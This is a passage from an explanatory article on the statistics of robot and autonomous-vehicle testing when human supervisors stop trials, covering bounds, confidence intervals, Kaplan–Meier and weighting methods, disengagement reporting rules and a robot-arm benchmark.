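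If a more nervous supervisor doubles *f* to 28.6% while *r* stays at 50%, the measured failure rate rises from 40% to 50% when stops count as failures, and from 20% to 23% when they are dropped. It stays at 15% when stops count as successes. A lab that changed supervisors between two versions of its software could easily mistake either increase for a change in the policy.

The counting rule may also influence the supervisor. A supervisor who wants the robot to do well has a reason to hesitate if stops count as failures, and a reason to stop the robot early if they count as successes. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat safety and autonomy as separate measures. They note that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe. This is a good reason not to use the number of stops as a measure of safety.

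### When 15% and 40% bound the answer

The first two rules bound θ because one assumes that every stopped trial would have failed and the other that none would. Dropping the stopped trials always gives an estimate between these bounds, here 20%, but θ may be higher or lower than that estimate.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of trials that the supervisor stopped, here 25 percentage points. A lab with three stops in 100 trials may not need a more elaborate method, but a lab with 25 probably does. Each time the lab can establish how a stopped trial would have ended, perhaps because the pen had already rolled out of reach, the gap narrows by one point.

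Readers can work out the bounds if the lab publishes the numbers of failures, stops and finishes. An "intervention rate" may not be enough. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, defines that rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over trials, and pairs it with the success rate. In the running example, if a stop stays active until minute 10, interventions take up 115 of 1,000 minutes, or 11.5%. If the lab counts only the moment the supervisor presses the button, the rate is close to zero. The definition makes sense for a robot that asks for help many times in one task, but readers cannot learn from either figure that the supervisor cut short a quarter of the trials.

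The bounds hold if a stop only hides a trial's outcome, but they can fail if the stop itself causes a failure. Suppose another 100 trials had the same totals, but three of the 15 failures happened because the emergency stop jerked the arm and made it drop a cup. If those three trials and all the other stopped ones would have finished safely, θ is 12%, which is below the lower bound of 15%. Counting the three as stopped trials with unknown outcomes corrects the range to 12% to 40%. In practice, failures caused by a stop can be hard to tell from failures that the stop came too late to prevent. A cup that hits the floor half a second after the supervisor presses the button may have been slipping already, or the braking may have shaken it loose.

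The upper bound of 40% may also be too low if a lab records trials that finished with the supervisor's help as ordinary finishes, because some of them might have failed without that help.

The bounds are harder to repair when the supervisor's presence changes the scene. A person beside the table may block a camera or the arm's path, and a policy may have learned to move more slowly near people. All 100 trials, including the 60 that finished, then took place in a scene that will change once the supervisor leaves, so θ could lie below 15% or above 40%.

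*Tripwire* (2026) gives some idea of how much a person's presence can affect a robot's success rate, although the person in that study was there to disturb the robot, not to supervise it. With the person in the scene, the tested control method's success rate was only 39% to 53% of its rate without the person, depending on the policy it was guiding. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a trial could not count as a success if the robot touched the person. A supervisor who stands still and out of reach would presumably have a much smaller effect, and one who watches by camera with a remote stop button might have almost none.

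### Add the sampling error

Each of these figures also needs an interval to allow for chance. Wilson's is a good default for a proportion. It contains every true failure rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of what that rate predicts. With *n* trials, an observed share *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

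| Rule | Estimate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stops count as failures | 40% | 30.9% to 49.8% |
| Stops count as successes | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| Stopped trials dropped | 20% | 12.5% to 30.4% |

An "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation and tends to be slightly wider. For 15 failures in 100 trials, it runs from 8.6% to 23.5%. The difference in width rarely matters compared with the gap between the results of the counting rules.

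A lab can allow for both the stops and the sampling error by taking the bottom of the interval around 15% and the top of the interval around 40%, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 50%. With 1,000 trials in the same proportions, the range would shrink to about 13% to 43%.

An interval around a single rule's estimate allows for chance but not for the rule's bias, so running more trials can make a lab more confident of a wrong answer. Suppose again that θ is 30% and the lab drops the stopped trials. With 100 trials, the interval just reaches 30%. With 1,000, it runs from 17.3% to 23.0% and excludes the true value.

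Robot studies are often so small that the sampling error is large anyway. Telrandhe and Sharma report success rates of 78.7% and 65.6% for their two rules about when a robot should ask for help. Their intervals, 65.1% to 88.0% and 48.3% to 79.6%, match Wilson's formula for 37 successes in 47 attempts and 21 in 32. The intervals overlap so much that the 13-point difference could easily be due to chance.

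Zero failures need particular care. The textbook shortcut, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width, as if 100 clean trials had proved the robot perfect. A better approach is to ask which failure rates would make a clean record unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. So the lab can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. (For other numbers of trials, three divided by *n* is a close approximation. Wilson's upper limit is a little higher, 3.7%, because it belongs to a two-sided interval.)

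That reasoning assumes that all 100 trials ran to the end. If the supervisor stopped 25 trials and the other 75 finished, there were still zero failures, but the 3% limit applies only to the supervised failure rate. For θ, the lab has to allow for 25 failures in 100, which puts the upper end of Wilson's interval at 34%.

Counting even one stop as a failure can add many trials when the target is strict. To show with 95% confidence that θ is below 1%, a lab needs 299 trials with no failures and no stops. If the supervisor stops one trial and the lab counts it as a failure, it needs 473 trials in total.

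All these intervals treat the trials as independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Ten trials run in one afternoon with a loose gripper provide less information than ten spread over a month, but the formulas do not account for this.

### When the takeover is the event that gets counted

In tests of self-driving cars on public roads, analysts often count disengagements as failures instead of counting collisions, because collisions are rare and it can be difficult to decide who was responsible for them. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, typically because the car's software signals that a human should take over or the test driver decides to do so.

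Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analyzed reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the rate of disengagements because a car can disengage, return to autonomous mode and disengage again, which leaves no fixed number of trials from which to calculate a proportion. In their model, a car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is a baseline rate per thousand miles, which may change over time, multiplied by the miles it drove that day, in thousands. They fitted several curves to the baseline rate, including some from software testing, where a falling curve means that engineers are removing faults faster than they add them.

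In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) fitted a simpler model to the same companies' monthly totals. The last column below comes from their analysis, and the other figures come from Hong and colleagues.

| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be zero) |
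| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be zero) |

Pan and colleagues found that the variance in Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what their model of independent events predicts. They widened the margin of error to account for this, and Waymo's decline, which had looked borderline, was no longer distinguishable from zero. A lab whose robot failures cluster on bad days should widen its binomial intervals for the same reason.

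These models estimate how often somebody or something ends autonomous driving. In the notation of the robot trials, that is θ*r* + (1 − θ)*f*, the stops alone, which is 25% in the running example. This rate includes needless takeovers but leaves out failures that nobody stopped, so unlike the 40%, it is not an upper bound on θ. If 15 of the 25 stopped trials would have failed, θ is 30% and the stop rate is five points too low. A driver who stopped paying attention would lower the stop rate without making the car safer. Pan and colleagues themselves call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" that misses hazardous behavior when nobody takes over.

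They also warn against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the model accounts for severity. For example, if a fleet has 200 disengagements and two collisions, doubling the collisions raises the total number of events by only 1%, from 202 to 204.

A trend can also mislead, because drivers change along with the software. According to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, the California reports for 2014 to 2019 show that car-initiated disengagements fell as the miles accumulated, while driver-initiated ones rose slightly. DEKRA's Thomas Wagner suggests that drivers may have lost confidence in the technology or may have learned its limits. If they had learned its limits, some of the extra takeovers could reflect better supervision, which the count alone doesn't distinguish from worse driving by the car.

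The same ambiguity affects decisions that rest on the count. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed tests that a fleet passes if its disengagements don't exceed a maximum. They choose the number of cars, the length of the test and the maximum to balance the risk of passing an unreliable fleet by chance against the risk of failing a reliable one by chance. However well they choose these numbers, overcautious drivers could still cause a reliable fleet to fail, and inattentive drivers could let an unreliable one pass.

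### California's new reporting rule

California has since changed what companies must report. Under the old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. (It had a similar provision for cars without a driver.) That wording seems to exclude a driver who takes over out of mild unease, but companies could differ on what safety "required".

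When the California DMV announced the figures for the year to November 2025, it warned that these reports were not designed for comparing companies (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). People still read them as a measure of how good the technology is. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the developer Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, which means that its disengagements per mile more than tripled. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could explain the increase.

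California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the measure should be dropped because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", though the rule's own text is narrower. In the terms used here, the complaint is that *f* was too high.

The replacement, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires companies to report monthly each time a test driver took over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report these takeovers even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. *USA*, a notice from the certification company TÜV Rheinland, gives April 28, 2026 as the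 date the regulations took effect. The reporting requirement became operative 120 days later, on August 26.

The new count should include fewer precautionary takeovers, so a drop after August 2026 would not show that the cars had improved. It may also miss some necessary takeovers. If every component works as designed but the car misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, it is unclear whether the car has malfunctioned. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but a company could read that phrase broadly or narrowly.

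Collisions and hard braking events go into a separate report. A hard braking event occurs when a car in autonomous mode, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, brakes harder than five metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least three metres per second. Hard braking is an imperfect sign of danger, since a car may brake hard because it is driving well. But sensors can measure it against a fixed threshold, so the count does not depend on when a nervous or inattentive driver decides to take over.

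## Treat stops as censored observations

The three counting rules treat a trial stopped at minute 9 like one stopped at minute 3, although the first had much less time left in which to fail. Survival analysis uses the stopping time by treating the trial as right-censored, meaning that it counts as free of failure up to the stop and contributes nothing after it.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

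Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. It builds the survival curve one failure time at a time. If *n* trials are running just before some minute and *d* of them fail at that minute, the share that gets through it is 1 − *d*/*n*. The estimated survival at time *t* is the product of these shares over all failure times up to *t*:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*/*n*)

| Minute | Trials running just before | Failures | Share that gets through | Survival so far |
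|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 95/100 = 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 80/85 = 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 8 | 70 | 5 | 65/70 = 92.9% | 83.0% |

Survival at minute 10 is 83.0%, so the estimate of θ is 17.0%. A stop doesn't lower the curve, but it removes a trial from the denominator, so each later failure lowers the curve more. Five failures lower it by 5 percentage points at minute 2 and by 6.4 at minute 8.

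Greenwood's formula gives the standard error:

*S*(*t*) × √(∑ *d* / [*n*(*n* − *d*)])

Here it comes to 4.0 points, for a 95% interval from 9.1% to 24.9%. As before, the interval allows only for chance.

The estimate is two points above the 15% of trials that visibly failed. Those two points are an estimate of the failures that the 25 stopped trials would have added had they continued. Every trial starts with a weight of 1. When ten trials stop at minute 3, the method divides their weight equally among the 85 that continue, so each now weighs 95/85, or 1.12. The five failures at minute 5 therefore count as 5.6. At minute 6, ten more trials stop and the method divides their weight among the 70 that continue, so each weighs 1.28. The five failures at minute 8 count as 6.4. With the first five failures, which each have a weight of 1, the total is 5 + 5.6 + 6.4 = 17.0, as before.

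The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the stopped trials would have failed at the same rate as the trials that kept running. It estimates that 12.6% of trials that got past minute 3 would fail later, which means 1.26 failures among the ten trials stopped then. The risk after minute 6 is 7.1%, or 0.71 failures among the ten trials stopped at that point. No trial failed after minute 9, so the last five stopped trials add none. The total is about 2 failures among the 25 stopped trials, so *q*, the share of stopped trials that would have failed, is about 0.08 under this estimate.

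Two is very low for a supervisor meant to prevent accidents, since it would mean that 23 of the 25 stops were unnecessary. It is also lower than the five implied by dropping the stopped trials, because Kaplan–Meier counts the minutes those trials ran without failing.

### Failures per hour

Some readers want a rate, such as failures per hour of operation. The simplest model that gives one assumes a constant hazard, λ, which means that a trial still running is as likely to fail in its ninth minute as in its first. The probability of running to time *t* without a failure is then *e*^(−λ*t*).

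The textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* shows how to estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed data most probable. A trial that fails at time *t* contributes λ*e*^(−λ*t*) to the likelihood, because it survived until *t* and then failed. A trial that ends without failure at time *t*, whether the supervisor stopped it or it finished, contributes only *e*^(−λ*t*). In the running example, the failed trials ran for 75 minutes in total, the stopped trials for 135 and the finished trials for 600. Multiplying all 100 contributions gives

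*L*(λ) = λ¹⁵ *e*^(−810λ)

The logarithm of this likelihood is 15 ln λ − 810λ. Its slope, 15/λ − 810, is zero when λ = 15/810, so the estimate is the number of failures divided by the total running time, or 0.0185 failures per minute (1.11 per hour). An approximate 95% interval, based on the chi-square distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, runs from 0.62 to 1.74 per hour.

Discarding the stopped trials removes 135 minutes in which the policy ran without failing, but none of the failures, so the estimated failure rate rises to 15/675 per minute, or 1.33 per hour. There is no good reason to leave those minutes out when describing how the policy behaved under supervision.

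The failure probability for a ten-minute trial is 1 − *e*^(−10λ), where λ is the failure rate per minute. With the stopped trials included, this gives 16.9%, almost the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The constant-hazard model makes the same assumption about the stops as Kaplan–Meier, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Both imply that about two of the stopped trials would have failed.

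A robot's hazard is often not constant, although assuming that it is makes trials of different lengths easier to compare. Picking up a cup may be riskier than carrying it, so failures per hour would depend on how much time the robot spends on each part of the job. A policy that has gone wrong once may also be more likely to go wrong again. And ten-minute trials can't show what happens in the fourth hour of a shift, when the motors are warm and small errors have had time to build up.

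### When the stopped trials are not like the others

Both estimates rely on independent censoring, the assumption that trials stopped at a given moment faced the same later risk as those still running. Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, distinguish a strict form from a loose one. The strict form requires the trials stopped at each moment to be representative of all the trials that had not failed by then. The loose form requires only that the hazard among the trials under observation match the hazard that all trials would have had without stops. Overgaard and Hansen prove that the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches the true curve as the number of trials grows if and only if the loose form holds.

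The loose form allows errors to cancel. For example, the ten trials stopped at minute 3 could have been unusually dangerous at minute 8, and the ten stopped at minute 6 unusually safe. A lab shouldn't count on such a coincidence, so to defend a Kaplan–Meier estimate it has to argue for the strict form. It has to base that argument on knowledge of the supervisor and the task, because the log doesn't record whether a stopped trial would have failed later.

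How a trial ended affects whether censoring biases the estimate. *OSCAR* (2026), a navigation method for mobile robots, uses Kaplan–Meier curves to predict how long different kinds of obstacle will block a path. If the robot takes another route before the obstacle has moved, the waiting time is right-censored. This doesn't bias the curve if the robot always leaves after the same fixed wait. If it leaves sooner whenever an obstacle looks permanent, the curve will underestimate how long such obstacles stay.

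Censoring that breaks the assumption is called informative, because the stop is evidence about what would have happened next. When supervisors stop trials that are about to fail, the estimate of θ is too low. If, as before, 15 of the 25 stopped trials would have failed, θ is 30% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 13 percentage points too low. When supervisors stop trials that are safer than average, the estimate is too high.

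With these counts, the Kaplan–Meier estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If every stop was needless, θ is 15%, and the estimate is two points too high. If every stop prevented a failure, θ is 40%, and the estimate is 23 points too low. The estimate can't be far too high because it already treats nearly all the stopped trials as ones that would not have failed.

In other data, the pessimistic error can be large. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Informative Censoring*, studied 441 patients who received convalescent plasma for COVID-19 in five New York hospitals in 2020. They first treated patients who went home as censored on the day of discharge, which gave an estimated 30-day mortality of 43.1%. Death records showed that 24.0% had died. The estimate was too high because the patients who went home tended to be younger and healthier, and the calculation applied to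 them the death rate of the increasingly sick group still in hospital.

A robot lab would make the same mistake if its supervisor ended trials early to save time once they were clearly going well. A growing proportion of the remaining trials would be troubled ones, and the estimated failure rate would be much too high.

### Drivers take over as danger grows

Which error is more likely depends on what prompts people to intervene. Drivers supervise a car's assistance system in much the same way as people supervise robots. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The cars steered and controlled their own speed while the driver watched the road. Each takeover has a clip covering the ten seconds before and after the system disengaged.

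Wang and Zhou looked for signs of danger in "looming", the speed at which a car is closing on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at two metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second, and will hit it in ten seconds if neither changes speed. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over. They used it to simulate one second of human driving from various points before a takeover, and compared the result with what the assisted car had done.

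The real driver was more likely to take over when the assisted car was closing in faster than the simulated driver would have. Each additional 0.01 per second of this excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second (95% interval: 11% to 31%), after adjusting for the current looming, the closing speed and the car's own speed. The analysis covered 1,887 occasions when one car was closing on another, 308 of which led to a takeover within three seconds.

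Excess looming improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly. On the measure that Wang and Zhou used, a perfect model would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored 0.756 without excess looming and 0.765 with it. The 0.756 matters more here because it shows that traffic conditions alone, with no information about the driver's hands or feet, predicted takeovers much better than chance. Drivers were therefore not stopping the system at random.

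The danger was often still growing when drivers took over. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the one ahead at disengagement, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. This suggests that a takeover tends to remove a riskier-than-average stretch of driving from the record, which makes the remaining record look too safe. It doesn't prove that a collision would have followed, because the driver was in control by then, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how the situation would have developed if the system had stayed on.

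Wang and Zhou set aside about 60% of the clips because the driver had taken over to turn, change lanes or stop for something like a red light. A lane change may have nothing to do with danger, but if the system cannot handle a red light, the car would probably have gone straight through without the driver. An analyst who censors all of these takeovers alike assumes that both kinds carried the same later risk as uninterrupted driving. This is another reason to record why each stop happened.

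Wang and Zhou's own analysis also had informative censoring. They used Kaplan–Meier to estimate how quickly a dangerous approach resolved after the takeover, meaning the car stopped closing in or the time to collision recovered. Of the 2,031 cases, 1,021 resolved within five seconds and 204 were still unresolved at that point. In another 772 cases, tracking of the car ahead ended first, and in the remaining 34 the driver first switched the assistance back on.

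The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 75.5% of cases resolved within five seconds, with an interval from 71.8% to 79.2%. Wang and Zhou warn that this estimate may be biased, because the car ahead may drop out of the record for reasons related to the danger. The danger was over if that car turned off the road, but it may have continued if the sensor merely lost the car. They add that their interval doesn't account for this possible bias. As the bounds in the previous section show, the share could be as low as 50%, if none of the 806 interrupted cases resolved in time, or as high as 90%, if all of them did.

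### Weight the trials that continued

If the log shows what the robot was doing when the supervisor stepped in, an analyst can correct for part of the bias with inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. This method passes the weight of a stopped trial only to running trials that were in a similar state, whereas ordinary Kaplan–Meier spreads it across all the trials still running.

Suppose the log shows that in 37 of the 100 trials the arm's route passed within 20 centimetres of the mannequin. Call these the near trials and the other 63 the far trials. Three far trials failed at minute 2, and the supervisor stopped none of the far trials until minute 9, after the last failure. The rest of the trouble was in the near trials:

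| Minute | Near trials running just before | What happened | Chance of not having been stopped | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 2 failures | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 stops | 25/35 = 0.714 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 failures | 0.714 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 stops | 0.714 × 10/20 = 0.357 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 failures | 0.357 | 2.8 |

The first step is to estimate the chance of being stopped in each state. At minute 3 the supervisor stopped 10 of the 35 near trials, so a near trial had a 71.4% chance of continuing. At minute 6 the supervisor stopped half of those left, so the chance of not being stopped at either minute was 35.7%.

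The second step is to give each trial that continued a weight of one divided by that chance. After minute 3, a near trial counts as 1.4 trials because it represents itself and its share of the trials that stopped. After minute 6, it counts as 2.8. The far trials keep a weight of 1 throughout because none of them was stopped before minute 9.

The weighted failures add up to 2 + 5 × 1.4 + 5 × 2.8 = 23 for the near trials and 3 for the far trials. The estimate of θ is therefore 26%, compared with 17% from the unweighted curve. It implies that 11 of the 25 stopped trials would have failed, rather than the two implied by the unweighted curve. The log's totals are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from knowing which trials the supervisor stopped. By minute 8, only 10 of the 70 trials still running were near ones, so the unweighted calculation mostly used safe far trials to represent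 dangerous near ones.

(Because these groups are fixed from the start, a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each, averaged in the proportions 37 to 63, gives the same 26%. Weighting becomes more useful when a trial's state changes as it runs.)

A real log has many variables, and most change from second to second. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, a study of methods for clinical trials, describes the usual way to calculate the weights. Researchers divide each patient's follow-up into visits and fit a logistic regression that predicts, from the patient's condition, whether the patient will be censored at the next visit. They multiply the predicted probabilities of remaining uncensored at each visit so far and divide one by the product to get the weight. For a robot, the visits could be one-second intervals, and the patient's condition could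 be the arm's distance from the mannequin, its speed and direction, and the force on the gripper.

Medical researchers use the weights for much the same purpose. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* applies them to estimate quantities that, like θ, fall under ICH's hypothetical strategy.

The model should include any factor that both prompts the supervisor to act and predicts failure. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends checking first which factors predict a patient's disappearance from the study, and then whether those factors also predict the outcome. Robot labs can find candidate factors by asking their supervisors what prompts them to act. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one participant waited a set time, 10 to 20 seconds, for the robot to free itself. A model of that person's stops would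 need to include the time since the robot last made progress, as well as its position.

Very large weights make the estimate unstable. In the example, the five failures at minute 8 account for 14 of the 26 percentage points, and if one of those trials had finished safely, the estimate would have dropped by 2.8 points. "Stabilised" weights reduce the problem somewhat by replacing the 1 on top of the fraction with the chance of continuing predicted from the starting conditions alone. Lin and colleagues used them and warn that standard software understates the margin of error, because it treats the weights as known when they are estimates. They recommend robust standard errors, which don't rely on that assumption.

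Their hospital data allow a rare test of the method because the true 30-day mortality is known to be 24.0%. Weighting lowered the estimate from 43.1% to 22.8%, close to the true value, though the interval was wide (14.6% to 30.2%). The cruder assumption that everyone who went home survived gave a slightly closer estimate, 24.6%, because nearly all of them did survive. The corresponding assumption for robots is that every stop was needless, and adopting it just because its counterpart worked for hospital discharges would be reckless.

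Weighting still needs independent censoring, but only in a weaker form, which *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls conditionally independent censoring. For robot trials, this means that among trials in the same logged state, the ones the supervisor stopped would have been no more likely to fail later than the ones that continued. If the supervisor heard the gripper slipping and the log has no sound, the stopped trials were more dangerous than their logged state indicates, and the weighted estimate of failure risk is still too low. The analyst can't detect this from the log, but can vary the assumed risk after a stop and see how much the estimate changes.

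More elaborate estimators don't remove the problem. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, combine the weights with a model that predicts survival directly, and use records of an old way of making decisions to evaluate a new one. Their estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it stays unbiased if either the model of the old decisions or the model of survival is right. But in both cases their proof also requires the model of censoring to be right. For a robot lab, that is the model of what makes the supervisor press the button, which is the model most likely to be wrong.

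### States in which the supervisor stops every trial

Weighting also fails if no trial in some state was allowed to continue. Suppose that at minute 6 the supervisor had stopped all 20 near trials instead of 10. Their chance of continuing would be zero, so the weight, which is one divided by that chance, would be undefined. No near trials would be left to observe at minute 8, and the 60 far trials still running couldn't take their place because the two groups behave differently.

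Each of those 20 trials already had a weight of 1.4, so together they represent 28 of the original 100. The weighted failures up to that point add up to 12. θ could be anywhere from 12% to 40%, depending on what would have happened to the near trials after minute 6.

The software may not warn of this. A logistic regression rarely predicts a probability of exactly zero, so it will often return a very small one, which produces a very large weight, or extrapolate from trials in other states. Ordinary Kaplan–Meier is worse because it would continue the curve using the far trials, none of which fails after minute 2, and report a θ of 10.6% with a plausible-looking interval.

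Voinot and colleagues' formal version of the requirement is that the chance of remaining uncensored must stay above some positive minimum throughout the period of interest, whatever a subject's characteristics. They point out that shortening the period can help. Here, a lab could report the failure rate for the first six minutes. That would be honest but of little use to a company whose robot needs ten minutes.

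Automatic stops often break this rule by design. If a safety device halts the arm whenever the force on it exceeds 50 newtons, no trial ever continues above 50 newtons, so weighting cannot correct for these stops even when the analyst knows exactly what triggers them. Human inconsistency is useful here because the alarming trials a supervisor sometimes lets run provide a comparison for those the supervisor stops. A lab using a mannequin and a silicone blade can create this comparison deliberately by randomly choosing some alarming trials in which the supervisor will not intervene. With a real hand on the table, the lab has to accept that it cannot estimate this part of θ.

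### A robot benchmark that censors timeouts but not safety stops

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) applied Kaplan–Meier to nearly a thousand runs of a real robot arm and had to decide which kinds of ending to treat as censoring. The arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy tested four publicly available policies: π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA, SmolVLA from Hugging Face, and ACT (Action Chunking Transformer). All four trained with their default settings on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation. For comparison, a person also worked the same arm by remote control for 396 runs.

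The scheduler chose the policy for each run at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The operator could intervene only with a safety stop. Each run involved several objects and had a time limit of 30 seconds per object, roughly ten times as long as the human needed.

Arkhangelskiy measured the time taken to move each object successfully. The event on the curve is therefore a success rather than the usual failure, and a good policy's curve rises quickly. Arkhangelskiy set an object's completion time to infinity if the arm lost it outside the bins, dropped it and had not picked it up by the end of the run, or was handling it when the operator made a safety stop. An attempt left unfinished when time ran out was right-censored, on the grounds that the policy was still working.

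| | Average seconds per object (capped at 240) | Speed relative to the human | Runs with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.5 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 | 6.4% | 18.6% |

Even the best policies took about seven times as long as the human. The results showed no clear difference between π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, while SmolVLA was clearly the worst. ACT was third on average time but had the best chance among the policies of beating the human on a randomly chosen object, because its successes tended to come early. Comparing whole curves also needed fewer runs than comparing success rates. With 25 runs per policy and object, a test based on the largest gap between two curves usually detected the difference between GR00T N1.6 and ACT. Comparing how many objects each had moved within 30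 or 60 seconds did not detect it reliably even with 30 runs.

Setting the completion time to infinity has a large effect on how a stop counts. Consider what it would do to the running example, where all 60 successful trials finish at minute 10. If the 25 stops and 15 failures all have infinite completion times, the estimated success rate is 60%. If the stops are censored instead, they leave the calculation before minute 10, and the success rate is 60 out of 75, or 80%. The first result matches the rule that counts stops as failures, and the second matches the rule that drops them. (The infinite time keeps a stopped attempt in the denominator for good, much as cumulative incidence does with a competing outcome.)

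Arkhangelskiy's choice is sensible for a benchmark of how much work a policy gets done on its own, because a robot that somebody had to stop did not move the object. Censoring the stops would have assumed that those attempts were as likely to succeed as any other, and would have inflated SmolVLA's score most. The choice is pessimistic as an estimate of what would have happened without the operator, since it sets *q* to 1, but that probably makes little difference to the ranking. A stop affects only one object in a run, three of the policies had few stops, and SmolVLA was far behind mainly because it was slow.

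The account of the stops leaves two points unclear. The stop rates in the table above come from the main results, but a later breakdown of failures gives 4.5% for π0.5, 2.9% for GR00T N1.6, zero for ACT and 12.2% for SmolVLA, without explaining the difference. One passage also lists "operator stopped" among the endings that lead to censoring, although the operator could only make safety stops. The published recordings should be enough to settle both points.

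The timeouts deserve more scrutiny than the stops because they ended between 64% and 89% of each policy's runs. Some of those policies may have been slow but on course to succeed. Others may have been repeating a movement that would never work, and for them an infinite time would have been more accurate. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tested robots in continuous runs of typically an hour, instead recorded an intervention whenever the robot exceeded the time limit for a task, just as it did when an operator hit the emergency stop.

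Censoring at a time limit is usually harmless because the limit is the same for every trial. In *PhAIL*, however, the objects in a run share one time budget. When the first few objects take longer, less time is left for the next, so short, censored attempts come disproportionately from slow runs. Arkhangelskiy found that times within a run were strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71), so an attempt cut short in a slow run would probably have been slow too. The censoring is therefore informative, even though it involves no human judgement, and probably makes the policies look somewhat faster than they are. Arkhangelskiy calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, which accounts for the correlation when estimating chance variation but does not remove this bias.

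## Treat stops as a competing outcome

Failures and stops in a robot trial are what statisticians call competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the other from being observed. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli faced the same problem in 1760 when he tried to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from the risk of dying of anything else, since someone who died of another cause could no longer die of smallpox. If the analyst treats a stop as an outcome in its own right, the log gives a direct estimate of how often the robot fails under supervision. The theory of competing risks also shows that the same log can establish little about θ.

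### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

A cause-specific hazard is the rate at which one kind of event happens at a given moment among the trials still running. In the running example, five of the 85 remaining trials fail at minute 5, so the failure hazard is 5.9%. At minute 6, the supervisor stops 10 of the remaining 80, so the stop hazard is 12.5%.

The cumulative incidence of failure is the probability that a trial has failed by a given time, with the supervisor present and free to stop it. To estimate it, the analyst takes each failure time in turn and multiplies the share of trials still running just before, *R*, by the failure hazard at that moment, *d*/*n*. The sum is the cumulative incidence:

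*I*(*t*) = ∑ *R* × *d*/*n*

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimate. The same calculation with the stop hazard gives the cumulative incidence of stops.

| Minute | Share running just before | Failure hazard | Stop hazard | Failed so far | Stopped so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 5/100 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 10/95 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 85% | 5/85 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 80% | 0 | 10/80 | 10% | 20% |
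| 8 | 70% | 5/70 | 0 | 15% | 20% |
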